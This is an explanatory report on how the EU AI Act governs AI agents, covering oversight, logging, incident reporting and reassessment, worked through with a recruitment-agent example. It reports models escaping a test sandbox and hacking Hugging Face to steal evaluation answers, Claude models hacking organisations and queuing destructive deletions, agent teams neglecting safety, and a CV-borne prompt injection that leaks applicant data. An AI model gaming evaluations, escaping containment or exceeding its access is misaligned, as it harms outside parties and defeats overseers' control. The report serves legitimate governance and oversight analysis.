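The harmonised standard for Article 15(5), CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, is still a draft, dated May 2026. It covers how providers should identify AI-specific threats, choose measures against them and test the result. It defines direct and indirect prompt injection, but its section on measures has only about a page on threats to generative models.

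A larger limitation for agents is that the draft standard, prEN 18282, covers only AI-specific security and leaves conventional IT security to other standards. Accounts, keys and expiry times seem to fall under conventional IT security, so a provider might follow the draft closely and still give its agent far too much access. Before the draft came out, Nannini and colleagues argued that any standard for this requirement would have to address privileges in the design of tool-using systems. Given the draft's scope, it is uncertain how fully the final version will do so.

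National standards bodies collected comments on prEN 18282 over the summer, and DIN (2026), the German body, accepted them until 15 July. The standard's catalogue entry lists 12 January 2027 as the publication date. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary measure that lets delayed AI standards skip the final vote if the first one is positive. If prEN 18282 skips the final vote, the summer's comments, including any that ask for more on agents, will have to wait for the next version.

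Following a standard gives providers a presumption of compliance only once the Commission cites it in the Official Journal. The Commission cited EN 18286 about three months after its adoption. At that pace, providers could rely on the cybersecurity standard from spring 2027, well before the first high-risk duties apply that December.

### Standards for agent identity

Work on agent identity is at an earlier stage. The NIST concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a November conference session by one of the paper's co-authors. NIST has published a summary of the comments and is still collecting more, according to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence"). NIST plans to produce a practice guide with example set-ups built from commercial products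 but has not published one yet. The guide would be voluntary and would not give providers a presumption of compliance with the AI Act.

The project will start with agents inside a single organisation that controls both the agents and the systems they use. Booth and colleagues leave agents from untrusted outside sources for possible later work, so the first version will not help an employer tell whether a message comes from a jobseeker's own agent or from an impostor.

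## What does human oversight of an agent require?

Human oversight requires a person who can follow what an agent is doing, disagree with it and stop it in time. Once its high-risk duties apply, the AI Act will require providers to make this possible and deployers to assign capable people to do it. Approving every step is rarely the best method, because people who see many requests tend to approve nearly all of them. Approval works better when reserved for the few actions that could do harm and are hard to undo.

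### What the provider must build in

Under Article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. Paragraph 3, as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires oversight measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider can build these measures into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or both.

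Paragraph 4 lists what the overseers must be able to do. For the recruitment agent, the overseer is usually a recruiter.

- **Understand the system (a).** The recruiter must know the agent's capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice when something is wrong. If the agent often misreads foreign qualifications, the recruiter needs to know that.
- **Resist over-reliance (b).** The recruiter must remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output too readily. A warning on the screen might satisfy this wording, but a recruiter can be aware of the bias and still give in to it.
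- **Interpret the output (c).** A score of 82 is of little use to a recruiter who does not know whether it compares the applicant with the others or counts how many requirements the applicant meets.
- **Override it (d).** The recruiter must be able to ignore the agent in a particular case, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. If the recruiter moves an applicant up the list, the agent should not move the applicant back down on its next run.
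- **Stop it (e).** The recruiter must be able to interrupt the agent with a "stop" button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

All five apply only "as appropriate and proportionate". Paragraph 5 is stricter, but it covers only remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. This rule has exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

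To check compliance, an authority could use anything from a simple checklist to a costly experiment on whether oversight works (*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, 2025). A checklist would confirm that the recruitment agent has a stop button, but only an experiment would show whether recruiters press it when they should.

### What the deployer must do

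Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, if the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk, it must also suspend use and inform both the market surveillance authority and the provider or distributor.

Gardhouse and colleagues see a gap between these two articles. They argue that the provider must design and explain oversight measures, but that the deployer does not have to implement them.

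The Act seems to require deployers to implement the human oversight measures that the provider specifies. The provider must describe these measures in the instructions for use, which deployers must follow. Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider", which would make little sense if implementation were optional. An employer that ignored an instruction to have a recruiter check every rejection would probably breach Article 26.

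The criticism is stronger on the quality of oversight. Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026) describes the work of law professor Melanie Fink, who groups the Act's requirements under the overseer's authority, understanding of the system and working environment. The Act is least specific about the working environment. It sets no minimum time per case or maximum caseload, so a well-trained recruiter with full authority could still have to check 400 applicants in a morning.

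The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, gives more detail in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). The checklist includes a maximum workload per shift, no other tasks during oversight work, and the authority to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal. It is a voluntary self-assessment for EU institutions, but an employer could use most of it unchanged.

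### Approval, supervision or review

A person can approve an action before the agent takes it, supervise the agent while it works, or review its actions afterwards. Approval can prevent a mistake, but the agent has to wait. Supervision lets the agent keep working but depends on someone noticing a problem in time. Review usually takes the least effort, but it helps the person affected only if someone can still correct the mistake.

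Nannini and colleagues conclude that review alone is not enough when an action is irreversible and the risk assessment shows that relying on review leaves an unacceptable risk. The system then needs a way for a person to intervene in real time, such as a confirmation prompt. They do not think Article 14 requires prior approval for actions whose remaining risk is acceptable.

An organisation can set a simple rule for human oversight based on whether an action is reversible and how much harm a mistake could do.

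| | Minor harm | Serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to undo** | Review a sample afterwards | Supervise, and check the result before anyone relies on it |
| **Hard to undo** | Set limits in advance and supervise | Require approval |

The European Commission's scientific and ethics advisers use similar criteria. In a joint statement of 16 November 2026, summarised in DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026), they call for stronger oversight of deployments that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse.

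The rule gives a different answer for each of the recruitment agent's main actions.

| Action | Can anyone undo it? | Possible harm | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking an interview | Yes, by moving it | Some inconvenience | Review afterwards |
| Ranking candidates | Yes, until the recruiter acts on the ranking | A good applicant loses the chance of a job | Supervision, and a check before the recruiter approves the shortlist |
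| Sending a rejection | Only in part, since the applicant may already have accepted another job | The same | Approval before sending |

Oversight of ranking is the easiest to get wrong, because a ranking changes nothing until someone uses it. If the agent ranks 300 applicants and the recruiter carefully reads only the top ten CVs, a strong applicant ranked 180th is still rejected. The recruiter should also read a random sample of low-ranked CVs before approving the shortlist.

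The employer can also make some actions easier to undo. If approved rejections wait in an outbox for a day, a recruiter who notices a mistake that afternoon can still cancel them.

Nannini and colleagues propose pausing only the steps that depend on the action awaiting approval, so the rest of the task can continue. For example, a hiring agent can keep booking interviews with shortlisted candidates while the rejection of another applicant awaits approval. If the shortlist is awaiting approval, the bookings have to wait too. After approval, the agent should check that the remaining steps still make sense, because an applicant may have withdrawn in the meantime.

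Spain's data protection authority has adopted a quicker test, which Nannini and colleagues also describe. Without human oversight, an agent should not combine untrusted input, access to sensitive data and autonomous action that affects people. The recruitment agent would combine all three if it could send rejections by itself. Its input is untrusted because applicants can write anything in a CV.

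Irreversible actions may be rare enough for people to approve them individually. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified 998,481 tool calls made through the company's public interface, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. But almost half of the calls came from software engineering, so the share would probably be much higher for an agent that mainly writes to applicants.

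### Why an agent is hard to stop

An agent is harder to switch off than a spam filter because it may have already changed something and be about to change something else. When someone switches off a spam filter, it just stops labelling messages, and the messages stay where they are.

Suppose a retailer stops its refund agent after the agent has paid a customer but before it has marked the order as refunded. When someone restarts the agent, it finds an open complaint and may pay the customer again.

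Stopping an agent may not stop work it has already passed to sub-agents, which are separate agents that handle parts of a task, or actions it has put in another system's queue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal session in which Claude queued deletions that would have cut off training jobs running on hundreds of processors. An automated check caught the commands before they ran. If the check had missed them, stopping Claude might not have removed them from the queue.

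Gardhouse and colleagues argue that rollbacks may fail for agents, partly because there is often no safe earlier state to return to. For example, nobody can unsend an email. They also doubt that kill switches will work, because someone has to specify in advance which events trigger them. That objection applies mainly to automatic switches. A person with a stop button doesn't need a list of triggers but does need to notice the problem, which is difficult when an agent can send 300 emails in the time it takes to read one.

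Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that Article 14(4) presupposes a degree of control that is difficult to establish over agents. But point (e) requires a halt in a safe state and does not mention returning to an earlier one, so the provider can define a safe state that the agent is able to reach. For the recruitment agent, a stop could work like this:

1. The calendar and email systems refuse any new request from the agent.
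2. The agent's software completes or cancels any record it is halfway through changing.
3. The stop reaches every sub-agent and cancels queued messages.
4. The recruiter gets a list of what the agent has finished and what it has left open.

The recruiter can then repair the damage with new actions, such as writing to an applicant the agent rejected by mistake. The stop has to work even if the agent does not cooperate, because research that Nannini and colleagues cite shows that some models act against human oversight. The provider should also test the stop at several points in a task, since stopping an agent between two steps is much easier than stopping it in the middle of a payment.

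### How well people oversee agents

Anthropic's February 2026 study of its coding agent, Claude Code, examined how people supervise the agent among users who had signed up after 19 September 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions.

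Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong. The interruptions suggest that experienced users are paying attention, but not that they would catch a harmful action. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often stepped in to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%).

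Later figures are less reassuring. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone does not show that users were careless. But Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

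An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was using the results to justify making that check the default. The testers also had no projects of their own to lose, so people may do better in real work. The fall during a session is still a strong sign that frequent requests wear people down. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that this fatigue is real but points out that the automated check missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

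Such a check cannot replace the overseer of a high-risk system, because Article 14 requires oversight by natural persons. It can screen out routine requests so that the overseer sees only the unusual ones. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Oversight also seems to depend on what the person has to approve. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. Some may have wanted a different plan. Even so, a recruiter is more likely to think carefully about one shortlist than about 290 separate rejection emails.

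The most relevant evidence for hiring is an experiment by the European Commission's research service, described in EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025). HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. They were just as likely to follow the recommendations whether or not the system was programmed for fairness. In interviews and workshops, professionals often put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

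The software firm therefore cannot count on recruiters to correct a biased ranking and has to run its own tests for bias. Fink suggests that overseers are better suited to listening to the people affected than to double-checking the accuracy of a system's outputs, which people are not very good at. A recruiter could, for example, reconsider an applicant who explains a career break.

An employer can measure how attentive its overseers are. The EDPS recommends regularly planting errors and recording how quickly and accurately overseers respond, provided this harms nobody. Planted errors are more informative than the number of overrides, because a recruiter may never override the agent either because it works very well or because the recruiter has stopped reading its output. Frequent overrides are a bad sign, and the EDPS advises against putting a system into use if it needs frequent intervention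 to work properly.

### Responsibility in teams of agents

Having agents check one another is a less reliable way to reduce the work of overseers than it sounds. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 12 tasks and found that teams of agents can behave less ethically than single agents. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) later investigated why in *Aligning AI Teams*.

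In the main experiment by Srinivasan and colleagues, agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and lower costs. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model, and repeated most set-ups about 30 times.

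With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, the team's software caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's did. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and one to five points for the remaining two. In a second task, building a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A good result on one task therefore does not show that a team will be safe on another.

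Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They had another model read the agents' transcripts and record whether any agent tested the complete software, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Agents in teams did these things less often. Controlling for all three behaviours reduced the single agent's estimated advantage across the models from 24 percentage points to 4. The explanation was weaker for the news recommender, where these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

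Peer review and a group chat did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was for the project manager to write a safety specification for the whole system and make one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the software. In the sepsis task, this raised the share of cases caught by about 32 percentage points over the ordinary team. The safety lead alone raised it by 26 points and the specification alone by 15.

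All the models came from Anthropic, and the tasks forced a conflict between safety and business goals, so the size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary work. Overly cautious software would also score well on this measure, since treating every patient would catch every case. But the pattern is familiar from human organisations, and the remedy is easy to try.

If the software firm builds its recruitment agent from three smaller agents, it should make one of them responsible for the overall result. That agent would not count as a human overseer, so the recruiter also needs to see the whole process. A recruiter who checks only the final emails would not notice if the first agent had dropped twelve applicants because it could not open their files.

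### Does the overseer take the blame?

Fink warns that an overseer can become a "liability sponge", someone held responsible for failures they could not realistically have prevented. For example, a recruiter might approve 290 rejections in an afternoon, including those of twelve applicants whose files never opened, and then have to answer for all of them. Fink also warns against using a human overseer as an excuse to weaken other safeguards.

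Nannini and colleagues' reading of Article 14 is a good but partial answer to the claim that the law itself forces people into hopeless jobs. They read the article as requiring only appropriate and proportionate measures, so an employer does not need a person to approve every decision. Where approval is necessary, the recruiter must be able to understand and override what the agent proposes.

It does not settle who takes the blame when an employer creates such a job anyway. Articles 14 and 26 impose duties on the provider and the deployer, not on an individual recruiter, but neither limits how an employer may treat an overseer who missed an error.

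Removing the named person would make accountability harder to secure. *Better together*, an article on oversight and fairness under the Act, describes assigning oversight to people as a way to secure accountability, since an AI system cannot itself be liable, but concludes that the Act only partly puts this idea into effect. Holding a person accountable for a failure is fair only if they had the information, time and authority to prevent it.

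The EDPS recommends that organisations investigate the root cause of a failure instead of looking for a scapegoat. If the recruiter had twenty seconds per applicant and could not see the unopened files, the investigation should turn to the manager who set the caseload and the firm that designed the screen.

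## How are agents monitored, and which failures must be reported?

Organisations monitor an agent mainly through its logs, the automatic records of what it did. Under the AI Act, a high-risk agent must be able to produce these logs. Its deployer must monitor how it works, and its provider must collect and analyse performance data for as long as it is in use. If the agent causes serious harm, the provider must report this to an authority within 15 days, or sooner in the worst cases. This duty does not cover the best-known agent incidents of 2026, in which models under test hacked other companies, because the models were not high-risk systems.

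### What a useful log contains

A simple log might record that the refund agent paid a customer €60 at 14:05. That would not help anyone find out why. Because an agent's instructions, model and tools can all change, the log has to show which versions were running at the time. A useful log records:

- the instruction the agent was following
- the versions of the model and of each tool
- every tool call
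- the permission the agent used
- the data it read or changed
- the result, including errors
- whether a person or the agent started the action

Suppose the recruitment agent screens applicants for a warehouse job that requires a forklift licence. The log begins with what stays the same throughout the task: vacancy 212, version 14 of the instructions, the model version, and recruiter R-07, who started the task. The entries for applicant 0183 might then look like this:

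| Time | Started by | Action and tool version | Permission | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:02:14 | Agent | Open file (applicant database 5.1) | Read files, vacancy 212 | CV of 0183 | Two pages opened |
| 09:02:16 | Agent | Extract text (CV reader 2.4) | Read files, vacancy 212 | CV of 0183 | Text from page 1 only; page 2 is an image |
| 09:02:31 | Agent | Save ranking (applicant database 5.1) | Write rankings, vacancy 212 | Ranking of 0183 | 61st of 74; "no licence found" |
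| 11:40:05 | Recruiter R-07 | Change ranking (applicant database 5.1) | Recruiter's own account | Ranking of 0183 | Moved to 9th |

The third entry alone would suggest that the applicant has no licence, but the second shows that the agent never read page 2, where the licence was. The employer can search the log for other applicants whose CVs contained an image, and the software firm can fix the CV reader.

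The applicant database and the CV reader, rather than the agent, should write these log entries, because an agent that can edit its own log could damage it. The words "no licence found" are less reliable than the rest because the model wrote them.

### Who must keep the logs and watch the agent

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. The records must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by the provider and the deployer. The Act lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as the start and end of each use, and does not mention tool calls or model versions. But a firm that logged only the final rankings would struggle to show that its records serve those purposes, because they would not show the unread page.

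Articles 19 and 26(6) require the provider and the deployer each to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. If the recruitment agent runs on the software firm's servers, the firm keeps most of the log and the employer keeps the records in its own applicant database, so an investigator may need both. Six months can be too short for an employer that recruits graduates once a year, because it would delete one year's logs before it could compare them with the next year's.

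Article 26(5) requires the deployer to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and to suspend it when it seems to create a risk. If the deployer identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority. If it cannot reach the provider, it must file the report that the provider would otherwise have to file.

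### The provider's monitoring plan

Article 72 requires the provider to carry out post-market monitoring by actively and systematically collecting and analysing data on the system's performance to check whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, this monitoring must include how the system interacts with other AI systems, which matters for an agent that negotiates interview times with applicants' own agents.

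Each month, the software firm might compare how often men and women reach the top ten, count the files the agent could not read, and check whether the owner of any remote tool has changed it. These checks could also reveal behavioural drift, but most of them require data from employers. Employers must inform the firm only "where relevant", so the firm should specify in its contracts what data they will send and how often.

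The firm must set all this out in a plan in its technical documentation. The Act originally required the Commission to adopt a binding template. The EU's amending regulation replaced this requirement with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties begin for Annex III systems. Legislators wanted to let providers adapt monitoring to their own organisation.

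That flexibility suits agents, because a template written for products that stay the same might leave out changes to tools and models. The flexibility also lets the firm choose measures that make its agent look good. An authority can ask for the plan, but it would need to know enough about agents to notice what is missing.

### Detailed logs and the privacy of the people in them

The log of applicant 0183 records what the agent concluded about the applicant, and its timestamps also show how quickly the recruiter works. A manager could use it to check whether recruiters read CVs properly and to pressure the slow ones.

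Data protection law applies in full to personal data that companies process under the AI Act, as Article 2(7) confirms. The duty to keep logs for six months therefore does not allow companies to record everything, and data protection law overrides that duty where it provides otherwise.

The details most useful for investigating an incident are often the most sensitive. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers and deployers retain specific information and give it to incident investigators on request. This is a sensible compromise because investigators can see what happened without every manager having access to the information.

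The employer can reduce the risk further by having the log refer to a CV in the applicant database instead of copying it. The log can also store a hash that shows whether anyone has changed the file since. The employer must then keep the CV for as long as the log, so that the reference still works. The log can use applicant numbers instead of names, although these are still personal data because the employer can look them up.

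Monitoring for bias creates a more difficult conflict. An employer may be able to use health data under Article 4a to check whether the agent ranks disabled applicants lower, but it cannot give other parties access to that data, so it cannot send the software firm a list of disabled applicants with their rankings. It could compare the rankings itself and send only the totals, if the groups are large enough that the totals don't identify anyone. A small employer may have too few disabled applicants for a meaningful comparison, and the firm could not pool individual records from several employers to get a larger sample.

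### Which incidents are serious

Under Article 3(49), a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm. An unofficial online copy of the Act by Springlex (2024) includes a recital that lists them:

- death or serious damage to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
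- serious damage to property or the environment

The third kind of serious incident is the most likely for a recruitment agent. Missing one applicant's forklift licence is a mistake but probably not a serious incident. If the agent systematically ranks women lower after parental leave, that probably breaches EU law on equal treatment, and the firm would have to report it.

It is harder to say when the firm has found such a breach. A monthly report might show that women reach the top ten less often than men, which could reflect discrimination or a difference in who applied. Article 73 requires a report once a causal link between the system and the incident is reasonably likely, but does not specify how certain the firm must be that a breach occurred. Unclear terms like these drew broad criticism from industry, according to DLA Piper (2025).

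If a refund agent pays out €40,000 by mistake, Article 73 does not require anyone to report it, however serious the loss, because the agent is not a high-risk system.

### Deadlines and recipients

The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link or the reasonable likelihood of one. *Article 73* also sets deadlines, which run from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident.

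| What happened | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| A serious incident not covered below | 15 days |
| A person died | 10 days |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |

After a death, the provider must report as soon as it suspects the system was a cause. Broadly, an infringement is widespread if it breaches EU law protecting individuals and harms people in several member states. If employers in three member states use the recruitment agent and it discriminates in all of them, the firm may have two days to report it instead of fifteen.

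Two days is very little time to investigate an agent, but the firm can send an incomplete report first and the rest later. It is not entirely clear whether the firm's two days start when an employer learns of an incident, so the firm should require employers to pass on suspected incidents at once.

The report goes to the market surveillance authority of the member state where the incident occurred. Since the 2026 amendment, it goes to the AI Office if the AI Office supervises the system, for example because the same company made both the agent and its model. The AI Office then informs the authority in the provider's home country. A national authority has seven days to take appropriate measures and must immediately notify the Commission. If the incident concerns fundamental rights, the national authority also informs the bodies that protect them.

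If other EU laws already require equivalent reports from the provider of an Annex III system, Article 73 requires the provider to report only breaches of fundamental rights obligations. The same limit applies to AI in medical devices.

After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and correct the problem. It must inform the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. For an agent, clearing the memory or rewriting the instructions could destroy evidence. The provider can stop the agent at once, but it should copy the memory, instructions and tool settings before changing anything. It may be unable to preserve the model, because the model provider can update or withdraw it without asking.

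### The Commission's guidance

The Act required the Commission to publish guidance on serious incident reports by 2 August 2025. The Commission released a draft on 26 September 2025 and held a consultation until 7 November (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The draft clarifies definitions, gives practical examples and explains how the duty relates to other reporting laws. An accompanying template shows providers what information to include.

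The Commission does not appear to have adopted a final version of the guidance by early December 2026. Latvijas Banka, the Latvian central bank, still lists it as a draft on a page that reflects the 2026 amendment. According to the bank, the draft also covers how to assess causality and when a provider becomes aware of an incident. A provider can use the draft to prepare its procedures, but the details are likely to change.

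### Do the monitoring and reporting duties already apply?

The 2026 amendment postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules, the requirements for high-risk systems and the duties of providers and deployers. Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter, which generally began to apply on 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* concludes that both articles have applied since then to most AI in regulated products.

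This follows the wording of the postponement, but Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is also postponed. Until it applies, it is unclear which systems Articles 72 and 73 could cover. The exemption for older systems in Article 111(2) also suggests a later start. The duties therefore probably begin with the rest of the high-risk rules, in December 2027 for the recruitment agent. Until the Commission confirms this, a provider of AI in regulated products would be safer reporting any serious incident.

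### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a secure test environment and hacked into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The Next Web reported that the models reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. They were trying to cheat on their evaluation by stealing the hidden answers. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had hacked three organisations during cybersecurity tests.

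The attack on Hugging Face did real damage to another company's security, but the AI Act's reporting rules fit it poorly.

1. *Was it a high-risk system?* No. OpenAI was testing general-purpose models, not an agent intended for a use in Annex III. Article 73 and its deadlines do not apply.
2. *Does another reporting duty apply?* Probably. Article 55(1)(c), which act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes, requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The article sets no number of days, though the Code of Practice adds deadlines for its signatories.
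3. *Was it a serious incident?* This is uncertain. The four kinds of harm do not include a cyberattack as such, so the answer depends on whether the attack seriously damaged property or caused one of the other harms.
4. *Does the Act cover testing at all?* Lawyers dispute this. The Act exempts research and testing on a model before it reaches the market, and both companies' incidents happened during tests.

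On the last question, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission could also argue that the exemption protects work inside a laboratory and stopped applying once the models entered another company's systems. The case for the exemption would be weaker still for any model that was already on sale when the company tested it. A court would have to decide, but if the exemption covered attacks on outsiders, the Act would do little to address one of the most serious risks of advanced models.

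The Commission knew about the incidents despite the dispute. Officials said both companies had told them before the public knew, according to a July report carried by Euronext.

### Model, tool or deployer: who caused it?

Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of agent incidents into three types. System-related causes come from how developers built and trained the agent. Contextual causes come from what the agent encounters while working, such as a prompt injection. Cognitive causes are errors in how the agent handles a task, such as misunderstanding a request.

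The attack on Hugging Face probably had several causes. The models chose a forbidden way to get a high score, the test environment failed to contain them, and the outside software had a flaw. Removing any one cause might have prevented the attack. OpenAI made the models and ran the test, so one company had most of the records.

With the recruitment agent, the records are spread over several companies. Suppose an applicant hides an instruction in a CV, and the agent emails the details of 300 other applicants to a stranger. Each company could have contributed:

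| Company | Possible contribution | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | An update made the model easier to trick | The same test on the old and new versions |
| Owner of the CV reader | The tool passed on text that people cannot see | The tool's version and the exact text it returned |
| Software firm | It gave the agent an email tool that accepts any address | The system documentation |
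| Employer | It granted more access than the instructions allow | A record of permissions and who changed them |

This evidence closely matches what Ezell and colleagues say investigators need: activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the agent's tools. They also argue that existing incident reporting is not enough to understand what went wrong with an agent.

Even with all the evidence, the four companies may disagree about what caused the leak. The software firm could repeat the task with the old model to test whether the update was responsible. But the model provider may have withdrawn that version, and an agent can act differently each time it runs the same task. The firm would need many runs to show that the update made the leak more likely, and even then the other three factors could also have contributed.

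*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis in AI safety as "nascent". It mentions fault-tree analysis, a method that starts from the harm and works backwards through the failures that could have combined to cause it. Researchers have also used language models to suggest causes from incident reports, but these suggestions still need checking against the logs.

The firm should report the leak without waiting for the companies to settle their dispute. Reporting under Article 73 depends on whether the *AI system* directly or indirectly led to the harm, and the system includes both the model and the instructions around it. Each company's contribution matters later, when they decide what to fix and who pays.

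### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission began gathering information in August 2026 by sending requests to more than 30 AI companies in the US, Europe and Asia. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) called this its first regulatory move under the Act. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that OpenAI and Anthropic had also handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests.

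In November the Commission asked the two companies for more. According to Uuk, it wanted to know:

- how many incidents there had been
- where they had affected the EU
- how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response
- whether reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor are true

These questions appear to be based on Article 55, not Article 73. Article 55 also requires model providers to protect their models against security threats. Article 91 lets the Commission request the information it needs to check compliance. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls that power the foundation of enforcement, because the AI Office cannot judge a provider's compliance without reliable information. If the provider's answers are insufficient, the AI Office can test the model itself under Article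 92.

If a model's written reasoning reveals less about what it is doing, a company running it as an agent has to rely more on records from outside the model, such as which tools the agent called and what data it opened.

By 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. Stanciuc reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or January and lead to fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales.

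## When does a change to an agent require a new assessment?

A high-risk agent needs a new conformity assessment if a change that its provider did not foresee in the original assessment affects compliance with the AI Act or alters the agent's intended purpose. A recruitment agent clearly needs one if an employer starts using it to decide promotions. People often disagree about whether one is needed when the provider replaces the underlying model or the agent's memory grows. Providers can settle many of these cases before launch by deciding which changes to expect and how much the agent's behaviour may change.

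### The test for substantial modification

A change to an agent requires a new assessment if it is what the Act calls a substantial modification. Article 3(23), which Nannini and colleagues quote, sets three conditions, all of which the change must meet.

- **It happens after launch.** If the software firm launches its recruitment agent in January 2028, a ranking rule that it adds during testing in 2027 does not count.
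- **It was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment".** If the firm's assessment covered a yearly update to the list of recognised qualifications, that update is planned.
- **It affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems, or it modifies the intended purpose that the provider assessed.** Either effect is enough.

The word "affects" is vague. For example, an update that halves an agent's errors affects how well it meets the accuracy requirement, but few people would want that update to trigger a new assessment. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) suggests more precise criteria: new functions that create or increase risks, and significant changes in performance or in qualities such as bias and robustness.

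The recital explaining the rule is broader than the article. According to the European Commission's *Recital 128* page, a new assessment is appropriate whenever a change "may affect" compliance, for example a change of operating system or software architecture. Read literally, this could include a routine server upgrade. The article, which is binding, requires an actual effect on compliance, but a provider still has to check whether a change has one.

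The European Commission must issue guidelines on substantial modification, according to its *Article 96* page, but it does not appear to have published them by early December 2026.

### The new assessment and the exception for planned learning

Article 43(4), as the European Commission reproduces it, requires a new conformity assessment for a substantially modified system, even if the same deployer continues to use it. For the recruitment agent, the software firm would repeat its self-assessment. If an employer made the modification, the employer would become the provider and have to do the assessment itself.

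The firm may not have to repeat the whole assessment. Schnurr points out that, under the Commission's general guidance on product rules, a manufacturer need not repeat tests on aspects that a modification leaves unchanged. Adding a language for rejection emails would affect few tests, while replacing the model would affect nearly all of them.

Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after launch. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. Recital 128 describes this learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out" and adds that the provider must also have assessed the changes.

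The software firm could use the exception to let its agent learn from recruiters' corrections of misread foreign diplomas. The documentation might set a maximum error rate and allow the agent to change how it reads a diploma, but not how much weight it gives to experience. A statement that "the agent improves with use" would not be enough, because it does not specify the changes in advance.

### How the Blue Guide's test differs

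The idea of substantial modification comes from older EU product law, which the Commission explains in its Blue Guide. The guide is non-binding, but market surveillance authorities rely on it heavily. Its 2022 edition has a three-point test for software, and Nannini and colleagues compare that test with the Act.

| Question | Blue Guide | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Did the provider expect the change? | No, the initial risk assessment did not anticipate it | No, the initial conformity assessment did not foresee it |
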